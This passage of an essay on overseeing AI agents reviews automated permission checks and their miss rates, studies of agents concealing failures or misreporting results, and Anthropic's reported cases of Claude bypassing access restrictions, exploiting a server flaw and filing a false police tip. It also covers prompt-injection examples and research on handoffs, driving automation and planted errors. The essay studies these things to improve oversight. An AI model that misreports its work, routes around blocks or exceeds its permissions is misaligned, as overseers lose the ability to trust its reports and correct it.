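3. An AI model reviews everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

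The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removed so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into approving something. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flags. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

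The full check produced fewer false blocks than the first stage, but it also missed more. On 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full check missed 17%. With so few cases, the full check's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, when a user asked Claude to "clean up" a pull request, the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

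When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to grant full control of the account. The check detected the mismatch. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a similar check for the coding tool Cursor. The check can open files before allowing or blocking an action, because the safety of a command that runs a program can depend on what the program contains. Cursor's team also ran the check several times on the same case. If it allowed an action six times and blocked it four, they usually concluded that its instructions were too vague.

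Cursor's check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, whereas some business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. About 7% of chats lead to at least one interruption of the user. The check therefore bothers people much less, but Gomes and McPeak don't report how often it misses harmful actions, and a check can also reduce interruptions by letting more of those through.

### Can people stop watching?

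The trial makes a good case that human attention to an agent's actions is now dispensable. Together, testers and the automated check would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the check alone. Catching those six required a permission request before every action in all 1,053 sessions. The check doesn't tire, and its developers can correct its mistakes for everyone at once. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked it with invented dangerous actions, and after Anthropic strengthened it, its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%, a faster improvement than anyone has found a way to make in tired people.

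This argument seems right for clearly dangerous commands. An overseer who clicks through hundreds of requests adds very little and would do better to spend the time on something else. But Anthropic concedes that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who examines every action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

The argument also covers only dangers that someone can recognise from the command and the request. Suppose a museum asks an agent to move 40,000 membership records to a new system and remove duplicates. The agent treats any two members with the same surname, address and email as one person. Its commands are routine and fit the request, so an automated check wouldn't flag them. But the museum sells memberships to families who share an email address, and half of those family members can no longer get in. Someone at the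 museum would have spotted the problem at once if they had seen the plan.

Trade-offs raise the same difficulty. The agent might have to leave out ten years of donation history to finish before the weekend. Whether that is acceptable depends on who uses the history, which may not be written down anywhere. The agent should check the museum's files before it asks. If the answer isn't there, a more capable agent would guess better but still wouldn't know, and it isn't the agent's job to choose between the museum's priorities.

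The third gap is harm that nobody has thought to guard against. The software developer Willison (2026) agrees that the check is better than asking people to approve everything, but notes that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. In a test by an outside company, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models using the check. Willison wants more independent confirmation and gives an example of an attack that might get through. A software package's instructions tell the agent to run a program that fetches some files before running the tests. The program is malicious, but the instruction looks like ordinary setup.

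A person clicking "approve" would probably miss unfamiliar harm as well, so it is a poor reason to bring back permission requests. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do damage, which doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. A museum could give its agent a copy of the records, and withhold access to the originals and to email until the agent needs them.

### Dividing the decisions

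Suppose the museum's task takes six hours and 300 actions. The staff can decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, based on how hard each would be to undo and how much is at stake.

| Kind of action | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, little at stake | Renaming a column in a test copy | The agent goes ahead |
| Easy to undo, much at stake | Switching the ticket desk to the new records | The automated check, and the agent mentions it in its next progress note |
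| Hard to undo, little at stake | Emailing a test receipt to one colleague | The automated check |
| Hard to undo, much at stake | Deleting the old database | A person who knows what would be lost |

The last group is probably small. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, Claude judged only 0.8% of actions by business customers' agents to be irreversible. At that rate, the museum's task would include two or three such actions, though a task that involves emailing every member could have far more.

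Asking only about those few actions should help, since people are less tired and the requests are less familiar. But even early in their sessions, testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands, so the request also has to draw on something the overseer knows. To answer "Allow this command?", they have to read code. A better request would be: "I'm ready to delete the old database. It holds the only copy of payments before 2019, which I wasn't asked to move. Does the finance team still need them?" Nobody has compared the two kinds of request in a trial like Anthropic's, but the second gives the overseer a reason to stop and a question they can answer.

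The plan should also list these actions, along with how the agent understands the goal, what it is assuming and what it will do if a step fails. For the museum, the most useful line might be "I'll treat people with the same surname, address and email as one member." Vague wording is risky because people may later disagree about what they approved. If the agent writes only that it will "tidy up the old system", neither the overseer nor an automated check can tell whether that includes deleting it.

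A long plan, like a long summary, can hide an important assumption. The agent might start the plan with the three or four decisions the overseer could reasonably reverse, and list the remaining steps below for anyone who wants them.

### What a progress note should contain

No plan can cover everything that will go wrong, but progress notes let the overseer correct the agent before a mistake spreads. Under the interruption rule, a note justifies interrupting the overseer only if the answer could change what happens next. The best times to send one are therefore just before a step that is hard to undo and whenever the agent has had to depart from the plan.

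A useful note covers what has changed since the last one, what failed and what the agent used instead, the next step that would be hard to reverse, and any decision the overseer has to make. It also says what the agent will do if nobody answers. The museum's agent might write:

> The file of lapsed members won't open, so I departed from the plan and used a copy from last March, which may lack recent renewals. The other records are in the test system and match the originals. I'll start moving the live records at 2 p.m. and can reverse the move until midnight. Do you have a newer file of lapsed members? If I don't hear from you, I'll leave the lapsed members out and move everyone else.

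The missing file comes first because it is the only thing the overseer can act on. The default is cautious, so an overseer who is in a meeting loses some time but no data. If the agent instead planned to use the old copy unless told otherwise, silence would count as consent, and a busy overseer would be approving something they hadn't read. Sometimes the agent can't safely continue at all and has to return control mid-task, which takes more explanation than a progress note.

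"Is it OK to continue?" would be a poor ending to the note. The overseer may say yes by reflex, as with a permission request, and a yes gives the agent no information about lapsed members.

### Reports that hide failures

The quality of check-ins and reports depends on how well the agent describes what it did. Few people will read a log of six hours of actions, so the overseer usually judges the work by the summary.

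Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested what agents report when a task can't be done. They use "upward deception" for an agent hiding a failure from its user, as an employee might from a manager. Their definition compares two verdicts on whether the agent reached the goal, one from its final report and the other from the full record of its actions:

Φ(report, goal) > Φ(record, goal)

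Each verdict is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A report counts as deceptive if it implies success when the record shows failure, whatever the agent intended.

Guo and colleagues gave 11 AI models 200 simple tasks and arranged for something to go wrong. None of the users encouraged the models to lie. When the models couldn't open the file they needed, they failed to mention it in 62.5% of cases on average. In another set of tasks, the models couldn't read the file but there was one with a similar name next to it, and they used the second file without saying so in 54% of cases. When asked to download a document that didn't exist, they invented one and saved it under the requested name in 45% of cases. A model counted as honest if it gave any hint that the contents were made up.

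The task's setup greatly affected how often models hid the problem. Three models hid it in about 90% of cases when they had to answer in a fixed format, such as multiple choice, and in about 58% when they could answer freely. Many organisations require fixed formats because other software can read them. A museum that wants its agent to fill in a form should include a space for "could not complete" and another for "used a substitute". Telling the three models not to guess and to report anything unusual lowered concealment from about 75% to 35%. That instruction is well worth including, but it still leaves the overseer misinformed about a third of the time.

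These models were from 2025. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer ones on 1,532 tasks, each with a neutral version and a version that added a temptation in the form of pressure, a reward, weak checking or a conflict between goals. With weak checking, for example, a system might confirm only that the attachments were present and accept the agent's claim that it had reviewed them. On tasks that involved reporting tool results, the models misrepresented what had happened in an average of about 10% of neutral versions and 51% of tempting ones. On long tasks with changing information, the figures were 31% and 87%.

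Individual models differed widely from the averages. In the neutral long tasks, GPT 5.6-Sol misreported 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 5 58% of the time. Grok 4.5's rate rose from 3% to almost 100% when the tasks included a temptation to misreport, so a good record under ordinary conditions didn't guarantee honesty under pressure. Xu and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke misreporting, and another AI model judged the results, although it agreed with people on 97 of 100 sampled cases. The percentages are better for comparing conditions than for predicting how often an agent will mislead someone at work.

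The misreporting rate under temptation was lowest in software engineering (37%) and highest in medicine and the life sciences (74%), among ten areas of work. Xu and colleagues suggest that software engineering had the lowest rate because tests make false claims easier to expose. That is plausible, but they didn't vary the tests separately, and Claude Sonnet 5 misreported more in coding tasks than in tasks about tool results. If they are right, reports will be least reliable in the fields where overseers find them hardest to check.

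An agent can also succeed using methods its overseer would have refused. The formula doesn't count this, since the report and the record both show success. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives several examples. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. It bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and notified the government agencies whose websites were involved.

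Claude had also submitted a sensitive form on a real website. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), one model sent a police department a tip about a homicide and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access while it tests models.

Anthropic presents these as cases of unintended action, not of false reporting. But an overseer who got the data they wanted would have little reason to ask how the agent had obtained it, and "I collected the figures from the agency's website" would be true without telling them. The final report should therefore include any restriction the agent met, including blocks by the automated check, and what the agent did next. An agent that looks for another route after a block may find a safer one, or one that does the same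 damage. In one of Anthropic's internal cases, Claude couldn't upload a report to a company drive, so it tried to publish it on a public website.

### Putting failures first

The museum's agent could finish with this report:

> The move is complete. All 40,000 records are in the new system, and every check passed.

The checks count records and compare formats, so they pass even though the lapsed members' details are out of date. A more useful report would begin with what went wrong:

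> The records of 3,100 lapsed members come from a copy made last March, because the current file wouldn't open. Some may have renewed since, so someone should compare them with the payment list before reminders go out. The old database is still running because the automated check stopped me from deleting it before anyone had confirmed the backup. I switched the ticket desk to the new system at 3.40 p.m., and you can switch it back until midnight. I haven't tested renewals by phone. The other 36,900 records match the originals.

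The final report starts with what the overseer may have to act on. Failures and substitutions come first, then unfinished steps, changes that can still be reversed and anything untested. Successes come last because they need no action. If nothing went wrong, the agent can say so in one line, along with what it checked.

An agent could follow this order and still leave things out, so the overseer needs a way to check the report. Each statement can link to the part of the log that supports it, such as the error message from the file that wouldn't open. A second AI model can read the log and list failures that the report doesn't mention. The judging models in the experiments did something similar, and this is much easier to do for every task than having a person read 300 actions. The second model may miss some of the same failures as the first. Anthropic has described case studies in which agents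 altered records or hid a change to code, so the agent should not be able to edit its own log.

### Six hours and 300 actions

The museum could have its agent ask permission for all 300 actions. Or a staff member could review the plan, read four progress notes and finish with the report. To compare the two, suppose that out of 1,000 tasks like this one:

- 200 have a wrong assumption in the plan, such as merging family members, which takes ten hours to repair.
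- 50 include a dangerous action, such as deleting records with no backup, which takes 100 hours to repair.
- 100 involve a substitute for something that the agent couldn't open or find, which takes two hours to put right.

An overseer who spends ten seconds on each of 300 permission requests spends 50 minutes in total. The requests also arrive every 72 seconds on average, so the overseer can't do much else for six hours. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. At the museum's rate, such a user would get 1,000 requests a week.

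If the overseer catches dangerous actions at the trial's rates, 17% for the first 50 requests and 5% for the other 250, the average is 7%. At that rate, the overseer would stop three or four of the 50 dangerous actions. A wrong assumption or a substitute file is rarely visible in a single command, so suppose the overseer notices 5% of those.

Reviewing the plan takes 12 minutes, each of the four progress notes takes three, and the final report takes ten, for a total of 34 minutes. Suppose that reading the plan exposes half of the wrong assumptions. Suppose also that the agent conceals 31% of its substitutions, the average in Xu and colleagues' neutral long tasks, and that the overseer follows up on 80% of the disclosed ones. The overseer then finds about 55 of the 100 substitutions. The notes and report come too late to stop most dangerous actions, so the table counts none as stopped. An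 automated check that misses 17% of dangerous actions would stop about 42.

| Over 1,000 tasks | 300 requests each | Plan, four notes and report | The same, plus an automated check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumptions caught (of 200) | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Dangerous actions stopped (of 50) | 3–4 | 0 | About 42 |
| Substitutions found (of 100) | 5 | 55 | 55 |
| Repair time saved | 460 hours | 1,110 hours | 5,260 hours |
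| Overseer's time | 833 hours | 567 hours | 567 hours |

The permission requests take more of the overseer's time than they save in repairs. The plan, notes and report are worthwhile by themselves, but most of the benefit in the last column comes from the automated check. At the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured, the check will block about one harmless action per task, but the agent can usually find another way without asking the overseer.

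Without an automated check, the museum shouldn't rely on notes and a report alone, because they would let every dangerous action through. It could add permission requests for the two or three irreversible actions. If those included all the dangerous ones, and the overseer caught 17% as the testers did early on, the overseer would stop eight or nine of the 50. That is still a poor result, but it is more than the 300 requests stop, and it takes less than a minute of clicking. Not letting the assistant delete the old database until the next day would stop more.

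An overseer who really read all 300 requests would do better than the table suggests, but at 30 seconds each, this would take two and a half hours per task. If they stopped 60% of the dangerous actions, they would still stop fewer than the check does, and they would have to keep up that standard until the last request.

The value of the notes and report depends heavily on the agent's honesty. If it concealed 87% of its substitutions, as the models did under temptation, the overseer would find only about ten of the 100. The value of reviewing the plan depends more on how long a wrong assumption takes to repair. If each repair took four hours instead of ten, the plan, notes and report together would take 567 hours and save only 510. The museum could then save 100 hours of reading by dropping two of the progress notes, while keeping the ones that come before the live records are moved and before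 the old database is removed.

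## Handing control back to a person

When the museum's agent asks whether it may delete the old database, the overseer can say no and nothing changes. A handoff, when control passes from the automated system back to a person, is harder for the overseer. They have to work out what is going on, decide what to do and then do it, sometimes with little time. Doing nothing can be a bad decision. They may also be out of practice, since skills fade when a machine does the work.

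Situation awareness is knowing what is going on well enough to act. The engineer Mica Endsley's widely used definition has three parts: noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next. Takeover time is how long a person takes to resume control after a request or a critical event. It is much easier to measure than situation awareness, so researchers have measured it far more often.

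### How quickly drivers take over

The best-studied handoffs are in automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all of them in driving simulators. The mean of the 520 average take-over times was 2.72 seconds. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with the longest from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

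Drivers holding a phone or another device took about 1.3 seconds longer to take over, and people were about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Drivers also took much longer when they had more time available. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they used the time to check their mirrors and settle into position. A slow takeover can therefore be a careful one, while some studies found that drivers with little time braked or steered dangerously hard.

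Drivers vary widely in how long they need to take back control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton studied non-emergency handoffs, such as a planned motorway exit, by asking 26 people in a simulator to take over at 70 mph. The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At that speed, a car covers about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 in the longer one, so a system designed for the average driver would leave some people far too little room.

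Even the full range of takeover times is weak evidence of how well drivers understood the situation. Several of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed counted drivers as back in control once they had turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A driver can do either without noticing a lorry in the next lane.

### A one-second takeover

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, about a second after the autopilot disconnected, one of the two co-pilots announced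 that he had the controls.

That was an excellent response as measured by takeover time, but he then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and stalled. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, and a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, yet the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

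The warning also misled them, because it stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computers to treat as valid and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The crew knew they were flying the aircraft, but nothing in the cockpit gave them a single account of what had failed, which protection they had lost and what the aircraft was now doing.

### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. Software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

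| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down towards her phone |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, but holds back the brakes for a second and gives no alert | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
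| 0.02 | Hands over control | Steers left |

When the alert sounded, the car was less than four metres from the woman. Even the quickest average takeover in Zhang and colleagues' review took more than three times as long as the operator had left. An alert 1.2 seconds before the crash would also have been too late to stop the car, which needed 2.1 seconds of full braking, but it might have reduced the force of the impact.

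The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. This operator had been streaming a television show and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage.

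Uber held back the brakes because it feared false alarms and unnecessary violent manoeuvres. The concern was real, but the decision made the operator the main safeguard in situations where the software gave no alert. The software had shown signs of trouble much earlier, when it kept changing its classification of the woman, each time discarding the record of where she had been. An alert at every change might have worn operators out, but slowing the car while the classification was unstable would have allowed more time to react without alerting anyone.

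### Reminders that drivers learn to satisfy

Many cars now remind drivers to pay attention so that they are ready to take over. Researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how 14 people adapted to these reminders during a month with a Tesla (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024, *Finding windows of opportunity*). The car's Autopilot steers and controls speed while a sensor checks for turning force on the wheel. If the sensor detects none, the car shows a message and a flashing light, then plays sounds. A driver who still doesn't respond can't use Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

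By the fourth week, drivers set off 26% more first reminders per 1,000 miles than in the first week, but 64% fewer warnings escalated. They had learned how long they could ignore the road and how to stop the warning. Around the first reminders, the share of time they had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share they spent looking away from the road and the display rose by nine. After a reminder ended, they took their hands off again about a second sooner.

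The reminders were poor evidence of inattention. In 52% of the first-stage cases that Mueller and colleagues could classify, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it. The reminders also drew drivers' eyes to the central display. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first reminder and 56% while it was showing.

The study had only 14 drivers and didn't measure crash risk, so it can't show whether the reminders made driving safer or more dangerous. But it shows how quickly people learn the easiest response that a system accepts. In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS president David Harkey says drivers learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". In a second study that IIHS describes there, 29 people driving a Volvo ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more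 often with the automation on than without it.

An assistant that asks "Are you still following?" every ten minutes would probably teach its overseer the same kind of reflex.

### Cameras and rules in 2026

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes should be harder to satisfy than a sensor in the steering wheel. Since 7 July 2026, all new cars and vans in the EU must have a system that warns distracted drivers, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). At higher speeds, the limit is 3.5 seconds with the eyes off the road, according to Internet Info Agency's *EU Mandates Driver Distraction Warning Systems in All New Cars from 2026* (2026). A car at 110 km/h travels about 107 metres in that time. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* lists a proposal for a UN regulation based on the EU's. China's mandatory standard for driver assistance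 takes effect in January 2027, according to 华龙网's *智驾“强标”日前发布，明年1月实施* (2026).

The United States has no comparable federal guidelines for cars that steer themselves under a driver's supervision. The NTSB (2026) asked for standard performance requirements in March after it investigated two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. Both cars hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, and investigators concluded that the drivers had relied too much on the automation. David Shepardson reports that neither driver tried to brake and that the NTSB found Ford's driver monitoring ineffective against distraction. One driver had been drinking. The other was looking at the car's display just before impact, according to Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation*.

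BlueCruise already used a camera to monitor drivers. CBT News' *NTSB faults Ford BlueCruise* reports that, in the board's view, an updated version of the system would not have prevented either crash. We can't infer from two crashes how many others such cameras prevented. But they are a reason not to treat a camera as proof that a driver is ready to take over, because it can detect where drivers are looking but not whether they have understood what they see.

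US regulators are considering a change that would remove the handoff. *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* (Popa, 2026) contrasts this with the EU's decision to watch the driver more closely. No one can take over a car without a steering wheel, so its designers have to give it a safe way to stop.

### What carries over to software agents

Most software handoffs allow minutes or hours instead of seconds. The person can read an explanation, check it and ask a colleague, so the assistant rarely has a reason to hurry them. But extra time helps only if they can find what they need. The crew of flight 447 had more than four minutes, a long time by the standards of driving research, but did not recover the aircraft.

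A driver who looks up sees the road as it is now, but an engineer who opens an agent's log sees a list of past actions and has to infer the system's current state. The agent therefore has to describe the present situation, which a car mostly doesn't need to do. The log does have the advantage of preserving the history, whereas the operator in Tempe could not look back at where the woman had been walking.

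An agent can also usually pause, unlike a car in the middle lane of a motorway. Designers should use this ability, but stopping partway through a task isn't always safe. An agent that stops after removing the old access rules and before adding the new ones may leave private files open to everyone. The plan should therefore include safe stopping points, and the work between them should be short or easy to reverse.

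A late, unexplained handoff to someone who hasn't been following what's happening is dangerous in cars, aircraft and software. The procedure below for an assistant rests mostly on the analogy with vehicles, since all the experiments above involved them.

1. **Notice early that you are nearing your limits.** Repeated failures, changing explanations for the same error and growing departures from the plan are all signs. An agent that waits until it has run out of ideas may also have run out of time.
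2. **Reach a safe state.** Finish or undo the current step, start nothing new, and confirm that the live system still works.
3. **Say why control is returning.** "I need a decision about refunds" prepares the person for a different job from "I no longer have access to the server."
4. **Give the state, the history, the open options and the deadline, in that order.** The person needs to know what is true now before they can make sense of how it came about or what to do next.
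5. **Check that the person has taken over.** Until they have, the agent should keep the system safe and try someone else if nobody answers.
6. **Stay available.** The agent should answer questions, carry out checks and watch for changes, but take no further action that could conflict with the person's.

The order in the fourth step needs an exception. If the person has three minutes to act, the assistant should first give the deadline and the one action that would make the situation safe, and leave the history for later.

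The fifth step is easy to do badly. A person could click a button marked "I've taken over" without paying attention, just as a driver can nudge the steering wheel to satisfy a car's attention check. Pilots hand over an aircraft by saying aloud who has control and having the other pilot confirm it. An agent can do something similar by asking the person which option they want, then repeating back what it will do and what it is leaving to them. This settles who is in control and gives both sides a chance to catch a misunderstanding, though it doesn't prove that the person has understood.

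### Shortcuts that make handoffs worse

The driving research suggests that an agent could get a faster response by exaggerating the urgency. Drivers took over in an average of 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in those with little urgency, but the faster drivers had less time to look around. An engineer who wrongly believes that a system is losing data might restore last night's backup and erase a day of good records. A false deadline is manipulative, and it also takes away the extra time that is the main advantage of a software handoff over one in a car.

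Small tasks can keep a person awake for the handoff without keeping their attention on what they are overseeing. Tesla's drivers managed the task and ignored the road, much as the plant operators Bainbridge described wrote down readings without noticing them. Even a useful task can distract. Uber's operators had to look away from the road to record unusual events on a tablet.

Giving people a real share of the work is more promising. Some cars let the driver make small steering adjustments without switching the automation off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* found that drivers of these cars were 40–48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. This was a survey, so it didn't measure what drivers actually do. Similarly, an engineer could check the first batch of a long job and decide where the agent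 should stop. The engineer would then be better informed if the agent failed later.

The worst shortcut is to hand over control so late that the failure counts as the person's. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a team that scores its agent only on what goes wrong while the agent is in control will give a perfect score to an agent that hands over a minute before every failure. The US crash-reporting order for automated cars addresses this by covering any crash in which the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it.

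A fixed period would work less well for software, where a mistake may be discovered weeks later. A team can instead trace each failure to its cause and count it against the agent if the cause came before the handoff. The team should also count needless handoffs, or the agent will score well by passing every difficulty to somebody else.

### A migration that stops at 2 a.m.

Suppose a hotel chain has an agent copy ten million bookings into a new database overnight, at two million an hour. The agent starts at 11 p.m. At 2 a.m., with six million copied, the new database rejects a batch because some bookings have no payment currency. At 6.30 a.m., another program will use the new database to send invoices. The remaining four million bookings will take two hours to copy, so somebody has to decide by 4.30 what to do.

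A poor handoff message might wake the engineer on duty with this:

> CRITICAL: Migration FAILED at batch 61. Error: missing value in "currency". Manual intervention required immediately. See log.

The error is real, but "immediately" is false, and the engineer can't tell from the message whether guests can still book, which database is live or whether the agent is still running. A frightened engineer might restore the old database from its 11 p.m. backup, which would delete every booking made since then.

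A good message would be longer:

> I've stopped copying because 1,140 bookings have no currency, and a wrong guess could overcharge guests. Guests can still book. The old database is live and complete. The new one has six million of the ten million bookings, and nothing is using it yet. Copying went normally from 11 p.m. until 2 a.m. I tried the failed batch twice and removed the partial copies. I haven't changed the old database. You have three options. Option A is to leave out the 1,140 bookings and copy the rest, but those guests would get their invoices late. Option B is to have me fill in each hotel's local currency. I advise against this, because six of the 50 similar bookings I checked used a different one. Option C is to send the invoices from the old database and start again tomorrow night. The change takes five minutes. I need your decision by 4.30 a.m., because the invoices go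 out at 6.30 and copying takes two hours. If nobody has answered by then, I'll do C, as agreed in the plan. I'll repeat your choice back before I start, and I can run any checks you need.

The engineer should still verify the main claims, because an agent can be wrong about the state of a system or conceal a failure. But checking a claim is usually much quicker than finding the answer from scratch. The times below are assumptions for a competent engineer who has just woken up.

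| What the engineer must establish | After the poor message | After the good message |
|---|---|---|
| Whether guests can still book | Test the website and trace which database it uses: 10 minutes | Open one new booking: 2 minutes |
| What the new database contains | Count the records and look for duplicates: 15 minutes | Confirm the count: 3 minutes |
| Why the copying stopped | Read the log and find the faulty bookings: 15 minutes | Look at a few of them: 3 minutes |
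| What the agent has already tried | Search the log: 10 minutes | Check the two attempts: 1 minute |
| What happens if nobody acts | Search the schedules for anything that uses the new database: 20 minutes | Confirm the time of the invoices: 1 minute |
| What the choices are | Work them out: 20 minutes | Compare three: 5 minutes |
| Total | 90 minutes | 15 minutes |

With the poor message, the engineer could still decide by about 3.30 and meet the deadline. The greater risk is that they never think to look for the invoices. They might take their time fixing the currencies, or see that the website works and go back to bed. At 6.30 the other program would then send invoices from a database missing four million bookings.

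The good message also shows that the agent may not need to wake anyone. Option C is safe, takes five minutes and is already the plan's default. If starting again tomorrow would cause the hotel chain little trouble, the agent should choose C at 2 a.m. and ask the engineer about the missing currencies in the morning.

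## Planted errors, forced pauses and other tests of the overseer

A handoff shows whether an overseer is ready to take control, but only after the assistant has had a problem. An organisation can find out sooner by planting an error in ordinary work and seeing whether the reviewer catches it. It can also make reviewers stop and think before they approve anything. Planted errors involve some concealment and forced pauses take time, so both need a better justification than a general wish to keep reviewers alert.

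### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that made this known. Volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the searches contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. This effect differs from the vigilance decrement because it appears even when people can look at each picture for as long as they want.

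Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. The two settings differed in other ways, but the radiologists presumably tried at least as hard in the clinic, where they thought real patients were waiting.

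The low-prevalence effect seems to involve people's willingness to report a target more than their ability to spot one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average shift may be overestimated. Requiring more evidence is often sensible, because if only one code change in 500 has a defect, an odd-looking line is usually harmless. It becomes a problem when a miss does far more damage than a false alarm.

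People are also more likely to miss the rarer kinds of target. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a search game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So a code reviewer who often finds missing tests may still overlook a kind of security hole that turns up once a year.

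*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including slowing their responses and adding a second searcher. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of searches with common targets and telling people how they had done, but it also increased false alarms.

### How airports plant false threats

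Airports had been planting targets for years by then, through a system called threat image projection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it works:

1. The X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's real bag. It does this to between 1% and 4% of bags.
2. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, without knowing whether the item is real.
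3. A message immediately reveals whether the machine had planted a threat. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the false image. If it hadn't, staff inspect the bag.
4. The system records each planted threat as found or missed, and the share found is the screener's hit rate.

If the screener doesn't respond in time, another message reveals the miss (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). Screeners know that the system is in use but not which bags it will alter. Under EU rules, screeners with low hit rates get extra training, and at many airports they must pass a test before they return to screening.

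Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the hit rates with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners who found more planted images also did better in the covert tests, so the scores are a useful guide to who is better at finding real items. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the planted ones. Someone who catches 90% of planted errors may therefore catch a smaller share of real ones.

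Some planted images are too easy to recognise as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. The screeners judged that 34% were badly placed or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. If screeners learn to look for signs of a fake, their scores will rise without improving security.

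### Does planting help people find real targets?

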